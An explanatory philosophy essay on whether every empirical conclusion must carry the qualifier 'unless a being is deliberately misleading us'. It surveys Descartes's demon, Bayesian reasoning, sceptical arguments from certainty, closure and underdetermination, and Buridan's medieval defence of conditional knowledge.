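# Must every empirical conclusion carry the qualifier "unless a being is deliberately misleading us"?

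## The qualifier, the deceiver and the terms of the dispute

A cook puts a thermometer in a pan of water, reads 80 degrees and concludes that the water is at 80 degrees. A philosopher may object that, strictly, the cook should add the qualifier "unless a being is deliberately misleading us." The same qualifier could be added to every other conclusion that people draw from observation, from the age of the earth to the contents of a drawer. Whether all these conclusions must carry it, stated or unstated, is a question in epistemology, the branch of philosophy that deals with knowledge and the grounds for belief.

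A being with enough power could hold the column at 80 while the water was cold, or could leave the thermometer alone and alter the cook's vision or memory. A sound second thermometer would expose an ordinary fault in the first, such as a crack, but it would not rule out a deceiver, who could respond to the check by manipulating the second thermometer too. This is why the exception singles out deliberate deception, and why further observation does not obviously remove it. The deceiver hypothesis is that a being with enough power causes our evidence in order to make us believe falsehoods. Its rival, the real-world hypothesis, is the ordinary view that our experiences mostly come from the things they seem to show.

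Some deceivers mislead us about one thing, and others might mislead us about everything. A practical joker who swaps the kitchen thermometer for a rigged one deceives the cook about one matter, but the cook can use the rest of the kitchen to discover the trick. Zeus deceived on this scale when he fooled Ixion with a cloud in the likeness of Hera, a myth that Leitz (2022) recalls in *The Genealogy of Demonology*. A deceiver about everything would leave us no way to discover the deception. Leitz defines a "demon scenario" as one in which some broad or important class of things that we take for facts would be false, and which no evidence would distinguish from the real world. For example, researchers a century from now might keep brains alive in vats and feed them all the experiences of a philosophy student of the 2020s. The brains would believe that they have hands, and nothing they could notice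 would tell them otherwise. A real student could not notice anything that would rule out being one of these brains.

It also matters whether anyone has reason to suspect a deceiver. If the cook's brother has rigged thermometers before and was in the kitchen this morning, a sensible cook distrusts the reading for ordinary reasons. A being who merely might exist, and who has left no trace, is a harder case. Much of the dispute is about whether bare possibility is reason enough to mention such a being in the conclusion.

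### Descartes's demon

Descartes imagined the best-known deceiver in *Meditations on First Philosophy* (1641). Ancient sceptics had mostly relied on optical illusions, dreams and madness. According to Leitz, the idea of an all-deceiving being came from medieval theories of divine power, and sceptics began using it in their arguments only after Descartes.

Descartes had noticed how many falsehoods he had accepted since childhood, and he wanted a firm foundation for the sciences. In the First Meditation, he resolves to withhold assent from anything not completely certain, just as he would from an obvious falsehood, so a single reason for doubt is enough to set a belief aside. Since examining his beliefs one by one would take forever, he attacks what they rest on.

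Descartes notes in the First Meditation that nearly all his beliefs came through the senses, which sometimes deceive us about things that are tiny or far away. Prudence, he says, forbids full trust in anything that has deceived us even once. But this does not lead him to doubt that he is sitting by the fire in a winter gown with a sheet of paper in his hand. To doubt that, he thinks, he would have to resemble the madmen who swear that their heads are made of clay.

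But he also sleeps. He has often felt sure, in a dream, of the same fire and gown while lying undressed in bed, and on reflection he finds no conclusive mark that distinguishes waking from sleep. This step can be questioned because, as Leitz points out, ordinary dreams do have marks, such as clocks that don't keep a steady time and solid objects that a hand can pass through. If we accept the step, though, the paper and the hand both become doubtful. Painters who invent a satyr combine parts of real animals, and even a wholly novel creature needs real colours. Descartes reasons that dreams must likewise draw on real ingredients, such as shape, number, place and time. So physics, astronomy and medicine fall into doubt, but arithmetic and geometry do not, since two and three make five whether he is awake or asleep. The temperature of a pan of water is therefore already doubtful before Descartes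 introduces a deceiver.

Descartes introduces the deceiver to cast doubt on arithmetic. He has long believed that an all-powerful God made him. Such a God could have made everything appear exactly as it does now without there being any earth or sky, and could even make him go wrong each time he adds two and three. Descartes doesn't think God's goodness settles the matter, because if it ruled out constant deception it ought to rule out occasional deception too, and he plainly does err at times. Other people may prefer to deny that such a God exists and attribute their existence to fate or chance. Descartes thinks this makes things worse, since the less powerful the cause that produced him, the more likely he is to be so imperfect that he always goes wrong. He admits that he cannot answer these arguments and that there is legitimate room for doubt about every one of his former beliefs.

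Descartes introduces the malicious demon only after completing the argument, and he uses it for a different purpose. His old opinions keep coming back, and he concedes that they are "highly probable" and that it is "much more rational to believe than to deny them". To resist them, he decides to pretend for a time that they are false. He will suppose that an evil spirit, "supremely powerful and cunning", has put all its efforts into deceiving him, and that sky, earth, colours and sounds are traps for his credulity. Commentators disagree over whether this spirit and the God who could deceive are one hypothesis or two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descartes’ Epistemology* (1997) treats them as one, because each has supreme power and lacks goodness.

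### A test of certainty

Descartes did not believe in the demon or ask his readers to. He wrote in the synopsis of the *Meditations* that no one of sound mind has ever seriously doubted that there is a world or that human beings have bodies. In the Third Meditation he says that he has no cause to think there is a deceiving God, and that a doubt which depends on one is "very slight and, so to speak, metaphysical". He also kept the doubt out of practical life, saying that someone who starved to death for fear that all food might be poisoned would rightly be considered insane.

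Pierre Gassendi, a contemporary of Descartes, thought it would have been enough to state briefly that our knowledge is uncertain, without imagining a demon. Descartes replied that nobody sheds the errors of a lifetime so easily. He compared his procedure to that of a person who fears that a basket holds some rotten apples, tips them all out, and puts back only the sound ones. Imagining the demon makes the inspection as strict as he knows how to make it, since a belief that survives this doubt should survive any. Two centuries later, the American pragmatist C. S. Peirce objected that no one can doubt everything by deciding to, and that the attempt is mere self-deception. Descartes could accept that the doubt is not heartfelt, because a test of certainty needs only reasons for doubt, which he had offered.

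Descartes's belief that he exists passes the test. However much the demon deceives him, it can never make him nothing while he thinks that he is something, so "I am, I exist" is true whenever he thinks it. His beliefs about his experiences also pass, provided they are only about how things seem to him. There may be no light or heat, but he certainly seems to see light and feel heat. A cook who applied the test could keep the belief "I seem to see a thermometer at 80 degrees", but not the belief that the thermometer, the pan or the water exists.

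Philosophers dispute whether even "I exist" is wholly safe, because the doubt can work indirectly. Anyone who learns that a calculator is defective loses confidence in all its results, including the obvious ones. Similarly, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person who wonders whether some creator made the human mind defective has a reason to distrust whatever has seemed evident, without examining any particular belief. The person cannot doubt "I exist" or "two and three make five" while attending to it, but can doubt it again once their attention moves elsewhere.

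### The appeal to a truthful God

Descartes sets out to remove the doubt by proving that his maker is no deceiver. He finds in himself the idea of a supremely perfect being, and argues in the Third Meditation that only such a being could have caused it. The synopsis compares this to a craftsman's idea of a highly ingenious machine, whose ingenuity must have come from the craftsman's own skill or from another person's. He concludes that God does not deceive, because fraud and deception depend on some defect and a perfect being has none.

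This argument would imply that people never make mistakes, but they do. The Fourth Meditation therefore explains error as our own misuse of a good faculty. Judgement requires both the intellect, which presents something as being so, and the will, which assents or refuses. The will reaches further than the intellect, and we err when we assent to what we do not clearly understand. But when we perceive something clearly and distinctly, we cannot help assenting, and if we were wrong then, the fault would lie with our maker. So whatever we perceive clearly and distinctly must be true.

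Even if all this succeeds, it gives the cook limited help. The guarantee covers clear and distinct perceptions, but God may still permit errors in judgements based on the senses. Descartes argues in the Sixth Meditation that material things exist, but he rates those arguments as less firm and less evident than the ones about God and the mind. A truthful God would rule out a world of pure illusion but would not guarantee that any given thermometer is accurate.

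Early readers saw a deeper problem. Marin Mersenne, in the second set of objections to the *Meditations*, and Antoine Arnauld, in the fourth, objected that Descartes's reasoning is circular. He relies on clear and distinct perception to prove that God exists, and then relies on God to prove that such perception is trustworthy. A deceiver who could corrupt this perception could therefore also corrupt the proof.

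Most specialists reject the charge of circularity in this simple form, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but the ways out have their own problems. On one reading, the demon never threatened a special class of truths, which includes the premises of the proof. It is then hard to see why the doubt should apply to "two and three make five" but not to the much less obvious premise that a cause must contain at least as much reality as its effect. On a rival reading, the doubt applies to everything, and Descartes accepts his premises only because he cannot help it while he attends to them. The doubt should then return, and extend to the proof itself, as soon as his attention lapses. Lex Newman and Alan Nelson have suggested on his behalf that with long meditation God's existence becomes as self-evident as the evenness of the number two, and that the thought of a deceiving creator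 then no longer makes sense. That would help only those whose meditation brought them to such a state. Bernard Williams held that the system fails because the proofs of God are invalid, not because of the circle. His verdict seems right for the present question, since a proof that few people now accept cannot relieve everyone of the qualifier.

### What the qualifier grants

Under Descartes's rule, the cook should suspend judgement about the water's temperature. A sceptic goes further and concludes that the cook does not know the temperature and never could. Someone who adds the qualifier accepts the conclusion and acts on it, but attaches an exception, much as an engineer certifies a bridge for all loads short of an earthquake. This position is close to how Descartes regarded his old opinions before he introduced the demon, as open to doubt in some respect but still far more reasonable to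 believe than to deny. Some fourteenth-century philosophers had already defended a conditional certainty, and Descartes elsewhere allowed a "moral" certainty sufficient for the conduct of life.

How much the qualifier concedes depends on how one reads "unless". In logic, a cook's statement that "the water is at 80 degrees unless a being is misleading us" means "if no being is misleading us, the water is at 80 degrees". Someone could accept that conditional and have no opinion about the water's temperature. In ordinary speech, a person who says "the train leaves at nine unless there is a strike" usually expects a train at nine. Those who think the qualifier harmless tend to read it in the ordinary way, while a sceptic will insist that the cook is entitled only to the conditional.

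The qualifier is also narrower than the doubt it comes from, because it covers only deliberate deception. Descartes could raise the same worry without a deceiver, by supposing that chance had put his mind together badly. Someone who adds the qualifier because error is possible would therefore seem to need further clauses for dreams, madness and defective brains. A defender of the qualifier has to explain either what is special about deceivers or why the list should stop anywhere.

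### Credence and evidence

Several parties to the dispute argue in terms of probability. A credence is a degree of belief, between 0 and 1, that obeys the rules of probability. The prior probability of a hypothesis, or its prior, is its probability before one considers the evidence in question. The likelihood is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. People easily confuse this with the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence, but the two can differ greatly.

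Take a sack of 100 tulip bulbs, of which 10 will flower white and 90 red. Eight of the 10 white bulbs have a dark skin, and so do 18 of the 90 red ones. A gardener draws a bulb at random and sees that its skin is dark. The prior for white is 0.1. The likelihood of a dark skin is 0.8 if the bulb is white and 0.2 if it is red. Since the sack holds 26 dark bulbs and 8 of them are white, the gardener's credence in white should now be 8/26, or about 0.31. Bayes' theorem is the general rule behind this count. For a hypothesis H and evidence E, where P(H | E) stands for the probability of H given E:

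P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / [P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not-H) × P(not-H)]

With the gardener's numbers, the right-hand side is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), which again gives 0.31. The dark skin has tripled the credence in white, but red is still more likely because the initial credence in white was so low.

The calculation is easier to follow in odds. Before the draw, the odds on white were 1 to 9. A dark skin is four times as probable for a white bulb as for a red one, and multiplying the odds by this likelihood ratio of 4 gives 4 to 9. If dark skins had been equally common in both colours, the ratio would have been 1, the odds would have stayed at 1 to 9, and the gardener would have learned nothing about the flower from the skin.

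Leitz applies this to the brains in vats. Every experience is exactly as probable for an envatted brain as for the student whose life it copies, so the likelihood ratio is 1, and no experience is evidence for or against being in a vat. Even after a lifetime of experience, a person's credence in such a scenario should therefore equal the prior, and the question depends entirely on where that prior comes from. But the ratio is 1 only because, by stipulation, the researchers supply just the experiences a real student would have. This makes the scenario a narrow deceiver hypothesis, on which the being gives us exactly the experiences, or the kind of experiences, that we have. A broad deceiver hypothesis does not specify what the being shows us, so nothing fixes the likelihood ratio at 1.

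### Where philosophers stand

Few philosophers are sceptics about the external world. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports the results of the 2020 PhilPapers survey. Of the 7,685 philosophers invited from around the world, most of them faculty in English-speaking countries, 1,785 (23%) completed it. Among these respondents, 96 (5.4%) accepted or leaned towards scepticism. Another 79.5% favoured non-sceptical realism, the view that there is a world outside our minds and that we can know about it, and 6.6% favoured idealism, the view that reality is fundamentally mental.

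Philosophers do not agree, however, on what is wrong with scepticism. In the survey, 931 philosophers answered a question about which of six replies is the strongest.

| Reply | What its defenders hold | Accept or lean towards | Chose this reply only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | We may trust our senses because we cannot act or inquire without doing so. | 22.8% | 18.3% |
| Abductive | A real world explains our experiences better than a deceiver does. | 22.1% | 17.2% |
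| Epistemic externalist | Reliable senses can give us knowledge even if we cannot prove that they are reliable. | 18.9% | 14.6% |
| Dogmatist | Seeming to see a hand is by itself a reason to believe in the hand, with no need to rule out deceivers first. | 13.4% | 10.1% |
| Contextualist | The standard for "knowing" shifts with the conversation, and everyday claims meet the everyday standard. | 10.7% | 7.7% |
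| Semantic externalist | The words of a lifelong victim would refer to whatever causes the victim's experiences, so most of the victim's beliefs would be true. | 8.4% | 5.4% |

The shares overlap because respondents could endorse several replies. According to PhilPapers' *Response to external-world skepticism*, 9.6% accepted a combination and 9.5% were undecided. These figures deserve some caution because the respondents who answered this question were partly self-selected. Every respondent was asked about the external world, but Bourget and Chalmers made the question about replies compulsory for only one in six, and the others who answered it had chosen to take extra questions.

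Descartes's own reply, which relies on a truthful God, is not on the list. It would persuade few of these respondents, since only 18.9% accept or lean towards theism. The survey also didn't ask about the qualifier, which a philosopher can accept while rejecting scepticism. Those who favour the abductive reply consider the deceiver a worse explanation but still a possible one, so they have room for the qualifier. Semantic externalists have less need for it, because they can say that the water in the pan is at 80 degrees even if the cook has lived under a deceiver from birth.

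## The sceptic's case: the qualifier is owed, and it undoes the conclusion

The sceptic agrees that the cook must add the qualifier, and thinks that it undoes her conclusion. If the water is at 80 degrees unless a being is misleading the cook, and she cannot rule out such a being, then she does not know the temperature. She may not even have good reason to believe the water is at 80 degrees. Sceptics argue for such conclusions from certainty, closure and underdetermination, and a reply that defeats one of these arguments may not defeat the others.

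A belief about the temperature of water can be wrong for many ordinary reasons, so the sceptic does better to attack a belief that is as secure as the senses can make it. If someone in the best possible position cannot know, nobody in a worse position can. In *The Significance of Philosophical Scepticism*, the Canadian philosopher Barry Stroud (1984) uses this reasoning to explain why Descartes doubted the fire and the paper in front of him rather than a distant tower. In the kitchen, the best case is probably the cook's belief that she has hands, since they are in front of her in good light and she can feel the thermometer in them.

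### The argument from certainty

1. The cook knows that she has hands only if her evidence leaves no possibility of error.
2. A powerful enough being could make a handless cook see and feel exactly what she sees and feels now, so her evidence does leave a possibility of error.
3. Therefore she does not know that she has hands.

The first premise is infallibilism, the view that knowledge requires evidence that leaves no possibility of error. In the 1970s, the American philosopher Peter Unger defended the closely related view that knowledge requires absolute certainty. His first version, "A Defense of Skepticism" (1971), did not involve a deceiver. As Stoutenburg explains in *Unger's Argument from Absolute Terms*, Unger compared "certain" with "flat". A surface is flat only if it has no bumps, so a desk with tiny nicks is at best close to flat. That is why "very flat" can be paraphrased as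 "very nearly flat", while "very bumpy" does not mean "nearly bumpy". Similarly, a person is certain only if she has no doubt. Unger concluded that people know hardly anything, because there is hardly anything they don't doubt at least slightly.

Fred Dretske, another American philosopher, replied that such words are absolute only relative to a standard, so a road is flat if it has no bumps of the kind that matter in roads. Stoutenburg objects that a mirror is still flatter than the road, and on Unger's analysis this means the road is not flat. But someone who finds Dretske's suggestion plausible will also doubt Unger's analysis of "flatter".

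The 1971 argument concerns how confident people are, so it might not apply to a sufficiently stubborn cook. Unger (1974), in *An Argument for Skepticism*, covers this case by arguing that nobody ought to be absolutely certain of anything, special circumstances aside. He says that being certain means taking the attitude that no new experience could count against what one believes. Norman Malcolm, an opponent of scepticism, had taken this attitude towards an ink-bottle on his desk and thought it perfectly reasonable, but Unger thinks it dogmatic.

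To show this, Unger imagines a voice that tells him scientists have produced all his experiences artificially, and that predicts what he will experience next. He will fly to a planet whose inhabitants worship him for having only one mouth, return to find himself elected secretary-treasurer of an electricians' union, and discover that his body is full of fried shrimps when he opens it up. Over a couple of months, all this seems to happen. Unger's argument requires only that he should then become slightly less sure that there was ever an ink-bottle, not that he should believe the voice, because someone who is absolutely certain would not allow even that much doubt.

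Most people could grant Unger this much and still think that they know where their hands are. Fallibilists, who hold that one can know something on evidence that leaves error possible, deny the first premise. Without it, the mere possibility of a deceiver proves little. Gratton (1998), in *An Exorcism of an Evil Demon of Skepticism*, sets out the logic in reply to a later argument of Unger's. Let K stand for "the cook knows that she has hands", T for "she has hands" and ◇ for "possibly". Knowledge implies truth, so:

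- Necessarily, if K then T.
- ◇ not-T, because a deceiver is possible.
- Therefore ◇ not-K.

It follows only that the cook possibly doesn't know, which is compatible with her knowing. Gratton's derivation is correct, but it doesn't count against infallibilism, and a sceptic who has independent grounds for infallibilism needs no other premise to infer actual ignorance from possible error. The American philosopher David Lewis kept the requirement that evidence rule out every possibility of error, except those we may properly ignore.

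Even if the argument succeeds, the cook loses little. Unger readily allowed in 1971 that people hold many correct and reasonable beliefs. The cook could stop using the word "know" and still have a credence of 0.999999 that she has hands.

### The argument from closure

The next argument does not rely on certainty. In Unger's version, from his book *Ignorance* (1975), an evil scientist uses electrodes to make people falsely believe that there are rocks. The argument applies to the cook as follows.

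1. If the cook knows that she has hands, she can know that she is not the handless victim of a deceiver.
2. She cannot know that she is not the handless victim of a deceiver.
3. Therefore she does not know that she has hands.

The first premise rests on closure, the principle that someone who knows one thing, and knows that it implies a second, can know the second too. If closure also covered consequences people had never noticed, anyone who knew the axioms of arithmetic would know every theorem. The version Alspector-Kelly adopts in *Epistemic Closure* covers only someone who sees that the second thing follows and believes it for that reason. It is hard to see how such a person could fail to know it, and most philosophers treat closure as the default view.

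Having hands implies only that the cook is not a handless victim. A being could also deceive a cook who has hands, by feeding her images that happen to match them. Stroud makes the same point about dreams with a story of G. E. Moore's, in which a Duke of Devonshire dreamt that he was speaking in the House of Lords and woke to find that he was. The duke's belief while asleep was true, but it wasn't knowledge. To require the cook to rule out every kind of deceiver, the sceptic therefore needs a stronger principle than closure. This principle says that she must be able to rule out whatever she knows to be incompatible with her *knowing* that she has hands.

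The second premise depends on the claim that no test can expose a deceiver. As with the second thermometer, a being who controls the cook's experience could supply the result of any check on her hands, even an X-ray picture. Stroud shows why a cleverer test would not help in the case of dreaming, and his reasoning carries over to deceivers. Suppose there is a test that only an undeceived person can pass. The cook must first have learned that the test works, which is a fact about the world, and she could learn any such fact only if she already knew that nobody was deceiving her. She must also know that she has carried out the test and not merely had the experience of doing so. She could check the first test with a second, but she would then need a third to check the second.

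Stroud compares a person in this position to someone who wakes in a locked room full of television sets and wants to know what is happening outside. Switching on more sets produces more pictures, which may agree perfectly with the earlier ones, but the person still cannot tell from them whether any camera points at the street.

His regress assumes, however, that one must know that one is not dreaming before one can know anything else about the world. Stroud says this explicitly, and argues that nobody who accepts the condition can meet it, so we must either reject it or give up knowledge of the world. Moore reversed the argument. He knew that he had hands, so by closure he could know that he was not a handless victim. Both arguments are valid, and the choice between them depends on whether the claim that the cook knows she has hands is more plausible than the sceptic's second premise.

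### Does the sceptic raise the standard?

Stroud argues that the sceptic seems only to apply everyday standards consistently. This is his reply to the natural complaint that the sceptic has quietly replaced knowledge with something grander that nobody wanted. In his example, someone looks out of the window and says there is a goldfinch in the garden. Asked how she knows, she replies that it is yellow. But canaries are yellow too, so if she has nothing else to go on, she doesn't know that it is a goldfinch. Nobody thinks this challenge sets an eccentric standard.

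In Stroud's other example, a juror rules out a suspect whom witnesses place in Cleveland on the night of the crime, and then begins to suspect that the witnesses made the story up. Until the juror can dismiss that suspicion, the juror does not know where the suspect was, even though an invented story could happen to be true. Everyday practice thus seems to contain the stronger principle that the sceptic needs, because the juror has to exclude a possibility that is compatible with the suspect's having been in Cleveland but not with the juror's knowing it. The juror now lacks the same ordinary knowledge that the juror claimed before the suspicion arose, not "real knowledge" of some special kind.

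But everyday practice may not require people to exclude every such possibility. Jurors ask whether witnesses are friends of the accused, but not whether a demon planted the witnesses' memories, and they would not think a juror who insisted on that question unusually careful. Stroud acknowledges that no fully general rule could describe how we proceed in everyday life unless scepticism were true, and he leaves open how closely Descartes's inquiry follows ordinary procedure. A sceptic can reply that jurors don't raise the demon because doing so would waste time, and that this does not show they know there is none. Those who think a deceiver matters only when there is some reason to suspect one say that jurors don't ask about the demon because they don't need to. On their view, the cook can know that she has hands without first excluding the deceiver.

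Contextualists explain the same silence by saying that the standard changes with the setting. The jurors meet the standard that applies in the jury room, though they would fail the stricter one that applies in a philosophy seminar. The sceptic's premises would then be true in the seminar without making the jurors wrong.

### Denying closure

Dretske and the American philosopher Robert Nozick accepted that the cook cannot know she isn't a handless victim of deception, but they denied that this stops her from knowing she has hands.

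Nozick proposed in 1981 that a person knows something only if she would not believe it if it were false. Philosophers call this condition sensitivity. If the cook had no hands, the likely cause would be an accident, and she would have noticed. Her belief that she has hands is therefore sensitive. But if she were a handless victim, everything would seem as it does now, and she would still believe that she was not one, so that belief is not sensitive. On Nozick's account, then, she can know that she has hands but cannot know that she is not a handless victim, and closure is false.

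Nozick revised the condition to handle cases like the following. A grandmother sees her visiting grandson and seems to know that he is well. But if he had been ill, the family would have kept him away and told her he was fine, so she would have believed it anyway. The revised condition is that, if he had been ill, she would not have believed he was well by the same method, which was looking at him.

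Dretske reached a similar position through the example of a zoo visitor who sees a striped animal in the zebra pen and seems to know that it is a zebra. If it is a zebra, it is not a mule painted to look like one. But the visitor has done nothing to rule out a painted mule, which would look the same.

A simple calculation supports Dretske's claim that looking cannot settle the matter. Suppose that, before looking, the visitor has a credence of 0.9 that the pen holds a zebra, 0.001 that it holds a painted mule and 0.099 that it holds some other, unstriped animal. Seeing stripes eliminates the unstriped animals, so the credence in a zebra rises to 0.9/0.901, or about 0.9989, and the credence in a painted mule also rises, from 0.001 to about 0.0011. The stripes cannot be evidence against a painted mule, because that hypothesis predicts them. Defenders of closure reply that the visitor could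 already dismiss painted mules on background evidence, since reputable zoos rarely disguise their animals. This reply works well for the zoo but helps the cook less, because a being that deceived her about everything would have supplied her background evidence too.

Denying closure has serious drawbacks. One is having to accept sentences like "the cook knows that she has hands, but she doesn't know that she isn't a handless victim." Keith DeRose, whom *Tell Me Something I Don't Know* quotes, calls these "abominable conjunctions". Alspector-Kelly thinks they sound worse in the first person than in the third. He imagines that he and his wife read in a timetable that their train leaves in half an hour, and that while she fetches coffee he confirms with an agent that the timetable has not changed. He would happily say that she knows when the train leaves but doesn't know that the timetable is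 still correct. The example softens the objection, but it helps that he has checked the timetable himself, whereas nobody has checked that the cook isn't a handless victim.

A harder difficulty is that it is hard to give up closure in only one place. "The cook has hands" is logically equivalent to "the cook has hands and is not a handless victim", because the second half adds nothing to the first. It is very hard to deny that someone who knows one of these can infer and know the other, or that someone who knows that two things are both true can know each of them. Those two steps take the cook from knowing that she has hands to knowing that she is not a handless victim. Dretske accepted both steps, so his account as he wrote it is inconsistent. Nozick rejected the second step, but he allowed that whoever knows one thing can know that it *or* something else is true, which also leads to the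 same conclusion.

Sensitivity also has odd results when no deceiver is involved. Saul Kripke imagined a district full of fake barns in which only the real barns are red. A driver who sees a red barn would meet Nozick's original condition for knowing that it is a red barn, but not for knowing that it is a barn. The repair used in the grandmother case avoids this result, since inferring "barn" from "red barn" counts as a different method. But under the repair the driver knows that it is a barn, and many philosophers think that nobody surrounded by convincing fakes knows that. In another case, someone leaves a glass of ice cubes on a hot patio for four hours and surely knows that they have melted, but would have believed this even if a visitor had moved the glass to the fridge.

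Keeping closure also causes problems. A driver who remembers where she parked half an hour ago seems to know where her car is. It follows from the car's being there that nobody has stolen it since, but she does not seem to know that. Some philosophers, including Ernest Sosa, keep closure by replacing sensitivity with safety, which requires the belief to be true in all the nearby possible situations in which the person holds it. If deceivers are a remote possibility, the cook's belief that she is not a handless victim is safe, and the sceptic's second premise is false. But the belief would be just as safe if she had taken it from an astrologer, so safety alone can hardly make it knowledge. The reply also depends on externalism about knowledge, because whether deceivers are a remote possibility is a fact about the world that the cook need not be able to prove.

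### The argument from underdetermination

1. The cook is justified in believing that she has hands only if she has better reason to accept the real-world hypothesis than the deceiver hypothesis.
2. Her experience gives her no better reason, because a narrow deceiver would give her exactly the same experience.
3. She has no better reason from any other source.
4. Therefore she is not justified in believing that she has hands.

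Of the three arguments, only the underdetermination argument threatens ordinary confidence. People can lack knowledge and still have excellent reason to be confident. Someone who holds one ticket in a huge lottery does not know before the draw that it will lose, but would be foolish to count on winning. If the cook merely lacked knowledge that she has hands, she could still be confident that she has them and carry on cooking. But if the underdetermination argument succeeds, she has no more reason to believe in her hands than to believe that a being is faking them. Huemer (2016), in *Serious Theories and Skeptical Theories*, accordingly sets aside the sceptic who denies knowledge because of a tiny probability of error, and answers the one who denies justified belief.

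Unger wanted this stronger conclusion too. In 1975 he argued that if you are reasonable in believing something about the external world, you can be reasonable in believing that no evil scientist is deceiving you about it, but that experience can never give you any reason to believe this. His argument has the form of the closure argument, but it needs the same support as the argument from underdetermination, because something other than experience might give you a reason to believe that there is no such scientist.

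The starting odds matter a great deal, because experience does not change the odds on a narrow deceiver. A cook who started at even odds would still be there after forty years of using her hands, so she could be as confident as anyone needs to be only if she had started with much longer odds against the deceiver, such as a million to one. The sceptic must therefore show that nothing entitles the cook to the longer odds. The cook cannot defend them by pointing out how rarely people meet deceivers, since a deceiver could have made deceivers seem rare.

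It would not help the cook much to say that what lies behind her experience doesn't matter so long as everyone sees the same reading on the thermometer. Stroud points out that other people are part of the external world. If her experience gives her no reason to believe the thermometer exists, it also gives her no reason to believe that other people exist to read it.

The main replies deny different premises. Huemer rejects the second premise for a broad deceiver hypothesis, which he argues predicts our kind of experience badly, and the third for a narrow one, which he argues starts with a low probability. Dogmatists reject the first premise because they see no need to rule out deceivers beforehand. Semantic externalists question how the rival hypothesis is described. If most of a lifelong victim's beliefs are true, the cook has no hypothesis of massive error to rule out.

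### Baumann's case against the scenarios

Peter Baumann (2019), in *Brains in Vats?*, argues that sceptics gain nothing from brains in vats, and probably nothing from demons either. He takes each part of the story in turn. The operation is unnecessary, since the brain could always have been in its vat. The missing body is irrelevant, because a brain given a pair of hands would know no more about its surroundings. Strange wiring doesn't prevent knowledge, because a benevolent and well-informed scientist might use it to feed the brain reliable, true beliefs. He thinks the evil agent serves mainly to frighten us.

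According to Baumann, the sceptic can still appeal to the possibility that our beliefs are false or unreliable, but he finds no good argument for scepticism in either. Finding out that it is *true* that there is a tree by the house is about as hard as finding out that there is a tree by the house, so the sceptic still has to explain why this should be impossible. As for reliability, it is far from obvious that a driver must know that the fuel gauge works in order to know that there is petrol in the tank. Principles such as underdetermination would supply the missing step, but Baumann considers them contestable pieces of theory. One can dispute, for example, whether I must know that I am not talking to your identical twin in order to know that I am talking to you.

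He also rejects the second premise of the closure argument. A handless brain in a vat is both handless and a brain in a vat, and a person can know that a combination of claims is false by knowing that one of them is false. For example, we can know that the statement "two and two do not make four, and Goldbach's conjecture is false" is false without settling Goldbach's conjecture, a famous problem about prime numbers. Likewise, the cook knows that she has hands, so she knows that she is not a handless brain in a vat, even if she can never find out whether she is a brain in a vat with hands.

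If Baumann is right that the being adds nothing to the bare possibility of error, "unless a being is deliberately misleading us" amounts to "unless we are wrong", which hardly needs saying. But the being does add something, since a narrow deceiver combines the falsehood with exactly the experience that the truth would have produced. The argument from underdetermination depends on that combination, which Baumann overlooks by examining the parts separately. His point about handless brains also assumes that the cook knows she has hands, which a sceptic who accepts the underdetermination principle will not concede.

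## The case for conditional knowledge: the qualifier is true and does no harm

One can grant the sceptic that a deceiver is possible, add the qualifier, and still claim to know the temperature of the water. The best early defence of this position is John Buridan's, from fourteenth-century Paris. Buridan had more reason than most to worry about deceivers, because he believed in an all-powerful God who could deceive anyone at any moment without doing wrong, whereas Descartes only pretended that a demon existed.

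The worry had become pressing after 1277, when the Bishop of Paris condemned 219 propositions as heretical, including some that limited God's power. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Medieval Skepticism*, philosophers then regarded far more things as possible, including that God deceives us, sometimes or always.

### Cold fire and planted images

Nicholas of Autrecourt, who was at Paris in the same years as Buridan, drew the sceptical consequences in letters to Bernard of Arezzo, a Franciscan lecturer. As Zupko explains in *Buridan and Skepticism*, Nicholas held that certainty has no degrees and that, apart from matters of faith, we are certain only of the principle of non-contradiction and whatever we can reduce to it. But it is never a contradiction to say that one thing exists and another does not, so nobody can infer with certainty from the appearance of a stone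 that there is a stone.

Bernard seems to have answered that the inference is good when the appearance has a natural cause, or when we add the premise "God is not performing a miracle." Nicholas asked how Bernard could be certain that either condition held. He concluded that Aristotle had been certain of barely two conclusions in all his natural philosophy and metaphysics, and perhaps not even one. Zupko doubts that Nicholas was a sceptic himself, since Nicholas presented these results as the absurd consequences of Bernard's views.

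In the texts translated as *John Buridan on Scientific Knowledge*, Buridan raises strong objections to his own view. God could plant in your eye an image exactly like the one you now have of a white stone, with no stone there. While you slept, he could give you images a hundred times clearer than any real objects produce. Since you know nothing about God's will, you cannot say that he isn't doing so now. Generalising from experience looks no safer. If God made every piece of iron you touched feel hot, you would conclude that all iron is hot, based on as much experience as you now have for concluding that all fire is hot.

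Buridan admits that all this is possible, and that God could make a cold fire, but he denies that natural science has to rule it out. Apart from God's wisdom, which no creature can reach, he recognises three grades of "evidentness", his term for the quality in a belief that properly compels assent.

| Grade | What could make the belief false | Example | What it is enough for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | Nothing, not even God's power | Nothing can both be and not be | Any purpose, but the study of nature does not require it |
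| On the assumption of "the common course of nature" | Only a miracle | Every fire is hot | Natural science |
| Moral | Facts that a diligent person could not have discovered | This man is a murderer | Acting well |

Buridan's example of the moral grade is a magistrate who hangs a holy man. The testimony and other legal evidence made the man look like a murderer, and the magistrate had investigated as carefully as anyone could. Buridan says such a magistrate may act well and even meritoriously. But the magistrate did not know the man was guilty, because the man was innocent and nobody can know a falsehood. The scientist's belief about fire has to be both true and well supported.

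Buridan appeals to Aristotle's remark that we should not demand mathematical exactness in every subject, which a sceptic could call an excuse for lowering the standard until science can meet it. His better argument, which Zupko finds in Buridan's other writings, is that God could make a person believe a contradiction, although he cannot make one true. Buridan tells of asking some old women whether they could be sitting and not sitting at the same time. They said at once that they could not. When he asked whether God could bring it about, they answered that they didn't know, since God can do everything. So if the mere possibility of God's meddling with our minds disqualifies a belief, it also disqualifies our belief in Nicholas's own first principle, and no belief meets his standard.

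Buridan could not rule out divine deception by appealing to God's goodness, as William Crathorn had done at Oxford and Descartes did later. He reasoned that everything belongs to God absolutely, so God would do no wrong in annihilating the human race. It seemed to follow that God would do no wrong in giving somebody a false belief.

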